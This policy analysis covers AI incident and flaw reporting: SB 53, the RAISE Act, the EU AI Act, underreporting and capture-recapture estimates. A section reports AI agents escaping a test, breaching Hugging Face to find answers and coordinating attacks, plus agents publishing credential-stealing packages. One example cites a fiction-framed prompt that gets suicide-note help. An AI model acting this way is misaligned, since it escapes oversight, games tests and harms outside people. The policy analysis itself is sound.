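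Researchers could learn more by collecting reports from people affected by AI products. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes systems that gather individual reports about a particular AI product and look for patterns in them. A government or non-profit could, for instance, collect reports about an algorithm that several banks use to decide who gets a loan. One rejected applicant can't tell whether the algorithm is unfair, but 500 similar reports from the same neighborhood would justify demanding the banks' records. The paper identified no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

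### A trial of access

Supporters of access can't yet show how many harms outsiders would find by reading chats, and opponents can't show how many users would be exposed. A trial could measure both, using only conversations from people who had agreed to let vetted researchers read them.

An outside board would choose 60 questions about harm to users and randomly split them into two groups of 30. For the first group, the research teams could only send queries and receive totals. For the second, they could also read redacted chats in a secure room. Before the trial, the company would give the board a sealed list of the harms it already knew about. Clinicians and engineers would then judge which findings were real, serious and missing from that list, without knowing how the teams had obtained them.

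To measure the loss of privacy, the board would recruit another 400 volunteers willing to let professional attackers try to uncover their secrets. It would add the chats of 200 of them, chosen at random, to the data and leave out the rest. One group of attackers would work from the published totals, and another would have the same access as researchers in the secure room. *CLIOPATRA* recommends testing against stronger attackers than seem immediately practical, so the attackers should also be allowed to plant fake conversations.

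The 200 volunteers whose chats stayed out of the data would show how much attackers could guess without them. If attackers discovered a private fact about 10% of those volunteers and 11% of the ones whose chats were included, access would have exposed very little, but if the second figure were 40%, the protections would have failed. Even if attackers learned nothing about the 200 people in the data, the risk for people like them could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/200)), so a company with hundreds of millions of users would want a larger test before opening all its records.

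The board should decide in advance how much exposure it would accept for each serious harm discovered. If reading chats led to new findings on 12 of the 30 questions, compared with three for queries alone, and the attackers learned almost nothing extra, it would be hard to justify denying vetted researchers access to the chats. If reading chats led to new findings on only four questions, researchers should work from totals alone.

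## Mandatory incident reports and what they miss

Mandatory incident reporting requires a company to tell the government when its product seriously hurts somebody, much as US airlines have to report certain accidents. The company has to report even if no researcher asks, which helps because it can turn away most researchers who want its data, and those it lets in may not think to ask about the right harm.

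A legal duty to report incidents reduces the need to trust a company but can't remove it, because the company still has to notice the harm and decide whether it meets the legal definition. Current definitions in American law leave out most of the harm that chatbots do in everyday use.

### How to design a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They identified seven choices a government has to make about a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident counts, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

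The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. People admit mistakes more readily if nobody will punish them, but a government that wants to hold companies accountable needs penalties. Wei and Heim therefore think it may need separate systems for learning and for accountability. The best-known learning system collects voluntary reports about aviation safety and has received more than 2 million since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. A similar system for railroads attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI companies compete fiercely and keep much of their work secret, so their participation could easily be low too.

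Compulsory reporting can work, but companies look for gaps in the definition of what they must report. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

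A law that covers only injuries also misses most of the useful evidence, because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a death. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

Who reports also matters. A chatbot company has a record of the conversation, but a parent or a doctor is more likely to know what happened to the user. American pesticide reporting deals with a similar problem by drawing on farm workers, poison control centers, doctors and laboratories.

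Wei and Heim suggest that companies could report severe incidents soon after discovery and add details later. This lets officials respond to an emergency without waiting for a full investigation.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

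- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, results in harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

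New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories, listed in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), but its reporting deadline is much shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the time limit begins when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait until it is certain.

Two articles of the EU's AI Act require reports of any "serious incident". Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which includes an event that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It also covers serious harm to property or the environment and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.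 DLA Piper notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU: powerful general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes it happened | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for some of the gravest cases |
| Who gets the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office | A national authority or, for some companies, the AI Office |
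| What the law requires officials to publish | Anonymized yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymized yearly totals from 2028 | No reports or totals | No reports or totals |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Yes | From December 2027 for uses such as hiring |

*EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for companies, gives the deadlines for high-risk systems. In both American states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

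Neither state will release the reports themselves under its public records law. The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue because the state defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A company that expected a report to lead to an expensive lawsuit might prefer to risk the fine.

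### Three cases

The laws look very different when applied to a user's suicide after long chats, a wave of sexual deepfakes, and a biased hiring tool:

| Case | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after long chats | No report | No report | Probably, if a powerful general-purpose model contributed to the death |
| Wave of sexual deepfakes | No report | No report | Possibly, if a powerful general-purpose model made them |
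| Biased hiring tool | No report | No report | Not yet; from December 2027 for new or substantially modified tools |

A single suicide falls far below the American threshold for a catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but the phrase more naturally describes a model that escapes or ignores its operators than one that gives a terrible answer in its ordinary app. A lawyer could still argue that a chatbot is out of control if it encourages suicide against its maker's rules.

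The EU definition fits the suicide much better because it includes deaths to which a model contributed indirectly. But to report the death, the company would have to learn of it and judge its own product's role. If a user dies, the company may see only that the account is inactive, which also happens when someone switches to another chatbot.

Deepfakes don't meet the American definition because the victims usually suffer no physical injury and a person asked for the images. In the EU, widespread deepfakes could count as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy, but many image generators run on models too small for Article 55 to cover. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this foreseeable use (Orrick, *EU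 AI Act Update*, 2026). The ban gives victims and regulators a much stronger tool than a reporting duty, but it doesn't require companies to count the images.

A biased hiring tool would be the clearest case under the EU's rules for high-risk systems if those rules were fully in force. In July 2026, amendments moved the start date of the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in another chapter, so one could argue that its reporting duty already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and without them it is unclear which tools the duty covers.

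According to Orrick, a tool already on the market by the new date will be exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. A private employer could therefore use an old, biased tool for years without its maker having to report it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, argued that reporting could reveal harms that regulators hadn't thought to specify in advance. SB 53 loses most of that benefit because it covers only four narrow categories of incident. A company that doesn't have to report an incident under SB 53 may still have broken California's laws on companion chatbots or deepfakes.

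### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, SB 53 did not cover an incident of the kind that worried its supporters. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state emergency official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report because nobody had been hurt.

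OpenAI published an account anyway and told the EU's AI Office. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that even the EU duty was uncertain, because "serious harm to property" seems to mean damage to physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. OpenAI didn't report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The legal duty was the same in both months, so whether the regulator was told depended partly on how OpenAI interpreted that duty.

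At the same hearing, legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If California received no reports, outsiders couldn't tell whether no qualifying incidents had occurred or companies had ignored the law.

Several organizations have proposed stronger rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that companies report near misses and incidents during training and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the most serious ones. LawAI wants California to base reporting requirements on events that anyone can recognize, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack, instead of judgments about risk. It also wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because otherwise a company could avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

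Recommendations published in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) included expanded incident reporting. They aren't law, and most of the discussion still concerns catastrophes. Even under LawAI's proposal, a company would have to report the suicide only if the company thought it mattered for public health or safety. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override the state reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

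### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

An outsider who finds a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone has no incident to report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a proposal by 34 researchers, addresses this situation. According to a summary by Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, the researchers found that many people who discover flaws never report them, and that others tell only one developer even when the flaw affects several. The researchers propose legal protection for testers and a central system for distributing flaw reports.

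Suppose a tester discovers that asking for a farewell letter "for a novel" gets five companies' chatbots to help with suicide notes. If she tells only one company, users of the other four chatbots remain at risk, as do users of apps built on those four companies' models. A central office could repeat her test, send the results to all five developers and the makers of the apps, and record who fixed the problem.

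A flaw report describes what a system can do, while an incident report describes something that happened. Doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride and got bromide as an answer, which could be the basis for a flaw report. Their patient's poisoning belonged in an incident report. The flaw report would need the exact prompt, the model version and the number of attempts, so that others could reproduce the answer. The model incident form from Sidhu and colleagues also covers the version, along with how someone was using the system, who was affected and what may have contributed to the incident.

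Regulators should count reports of flaws separately from reports of incidents. One flaw can cause 500 incidents or none, and some incidents involve no technical flaw at all, as when a criminal uses a working image generator for blackmail. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) recommends separating them in the AI Incident Database, which had built up a backlog of reports about problems that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The paper calls these problems "issues" and treats them as warnings that an incident is likely unless somebody acts.

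A method for bypassing safeguards is more likely to leak when 50 companies know about it, so sending every flaw to every developer is risky. Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints could overwhelm the system. The central office would need enough staff to reject weak reports and to delay sharing the most dangerous ones until the main developers had a fix.

### What medicine shows about underreporting

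Medicine has collected reports of harm for decades, yet most harm still goes unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for adverse drug reactions, for instance by examining patients' records. The review compared the number of reactions each search found with the number that reached the official reporting system.

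In the median study, 94% of drug reactions were never reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings, but among 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85%.

Researchers can't simply use these percentages to estimate total reactions from a count of reports. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions, but at 82% it represents fewer than six, and at 98% it represents 50. The studies also used different methods, and even an intensive search misses some reactions, so the true unreported share may be higher.

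The systems in the review relied heavily on doctors who chose to report, so a legal duty might work better. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. A mandate can therefore add many reports to a database, but those reports could still cover only a small share of the harm.

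A company can also comply almost fully with a reporting law and still leave out nearly all the serious harm its product causes. Suppose its chatbot seriously harms 1,000 people. The company learns of 100 cases, correctly decides that 30 meet the legal definition, and reports 27 of those. It has reported 90% of the cases the law required it to report, but only 2.7% of all the cases of serious harm.

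Unlike drug makers, which can't watch patients take their pills, chatbot companies have the advantage of a record of every exchange until they delete it. But patients usually know which drugs they are taking, and doctors are trained to suspect them. Few doctors routinely ask about chatbots, and a user who has adopted a false belief may not think anything is wrong.

Researchers could repeat the medical studies for AI. They could ask every patient admitted to a group of psychiatric hospitals in one year about chatbot use, have clinicians identify the cases where it probably did harm, and check how many of those cases the regulator had received. This would be slow and expensive, and it would miss people who never went to a hospital.

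### Estimating what both lists miss

A cheaper method applies the calculation for two audit teams to lists that already exist. Suppose a company's list contains 400 incidents from one year, a list compiled by outsiders contains 150, and 20 incidents appear on both. The outsiders found 5% of the company's incidents, so if they also found 5% of all incidents, the total is 3,000:

400 × 150 / 20 = 3,000

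Together the lists contain 530 different incidents (400 + 150 − 20), so about 2,470 are on neither. Because the lists share only 20 incidents, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,000 to 4,800, even if chance is the only source of error.

The estimate also assumes that both lists cover the same period, places, products and definition of harm, that someone can tell when two entries describe the same incident, and that the entries are genuine. If 50 of the outsiders' 150 incidents had nothing to do with AI, and none of those 50 were on the company's list, the estimate would fall to 2,000.

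The hardest assumption to satisfy is that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Press coverage can easily break it. Suppose 40 of the outsiders' incidents appear in the news, and the company reports them only because journalists have called. Its list grows to 440 and the overlap to 60, so the estimate drops to 1,100, even though the real total is still 3,000:

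440 × 150 / 60 = 1,100

The estimate would also be too low if both sides tended to notice the same dramatic cases. Incident databases that rely on the news are more likely to include deaths than slow decline, and a company's staff probably pay more attention to deaths too.

If the two sides see different harms, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. For example, suppose half of the 3,000 incidents harm users and half harm other people, such as the victims of deepfakes. The company mostly learns about its users, while outsiders mostly hear from the other victims:

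| Who was harmed | True number | Company's list | Outsiders' list | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 360 | 15 | 3.6 |
| Other people | 1,500 | 40 | 135 | 3.6 |
| Total | 3,000 | 400 | 150 | 7.2 |

Each list has the same total as before, but the expected overlap has fallen from 20 to 7.2, which raises the estimate to about 8,300 (400 × 150 / 7.2). Calculating each row separately gives the right answer of 1,500 per row (360 × 15 / 3.6 and 40 × 135 / 3.6). In practice, an overlap of three or four incidents would be far too small for a reliable estimate, so researchers would need longer lists or several years of data.

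Neither calculation can find harms that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as lost friendships that nobody complained about.

### What regulators would need to publish

Researchers can't do this calculation from yearly totals, because they need to know which incidents appear on both lists. Publishing a full record of every case would solve this but expose victims. A regulator could instead collect the outsiders' list, match it privately with the company's, and publish how many incidents are on each list and how many are on both. California's law already provides for reports from members of the public, and New York's will from January 2027. Officials in both states, however, only have to review developers' reports.

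The regulator should break these numbers down by year, product, type of harm, severity, and whether the victim was a user. Everyone would have to use the same categories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, offers a possible starting point. It separates harm that begins with an AI system's errors, harm that begins with how people use the AI, and harm to wider systems such as the job market. Where the numbers are so small that readers might identify someone, the regulator could combine data from several years.

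It should also publish whether the company first learned of each group of incidents through its own monitoring, a user's complaint, a lawsuit or the press. In the example with the 40 news stories, researchers could then remove the reports that journalists had prompted. The company's list would shrink from 440 to 400 and the overlap from 60 to 20, returning the estimate to 3,000.

Finally, the regulator would need to publish how many reports it had rejected or merged as duplicates, any changes to its definitions, and how many people used each product. If a product had 10 million users, 3,000 incidents would mean about one for every 3,300 people, but only about one for every 167,000 if it had 500 million. The yearly summaries that California and New York plan do not have to include the overlap between reports or the number of users.
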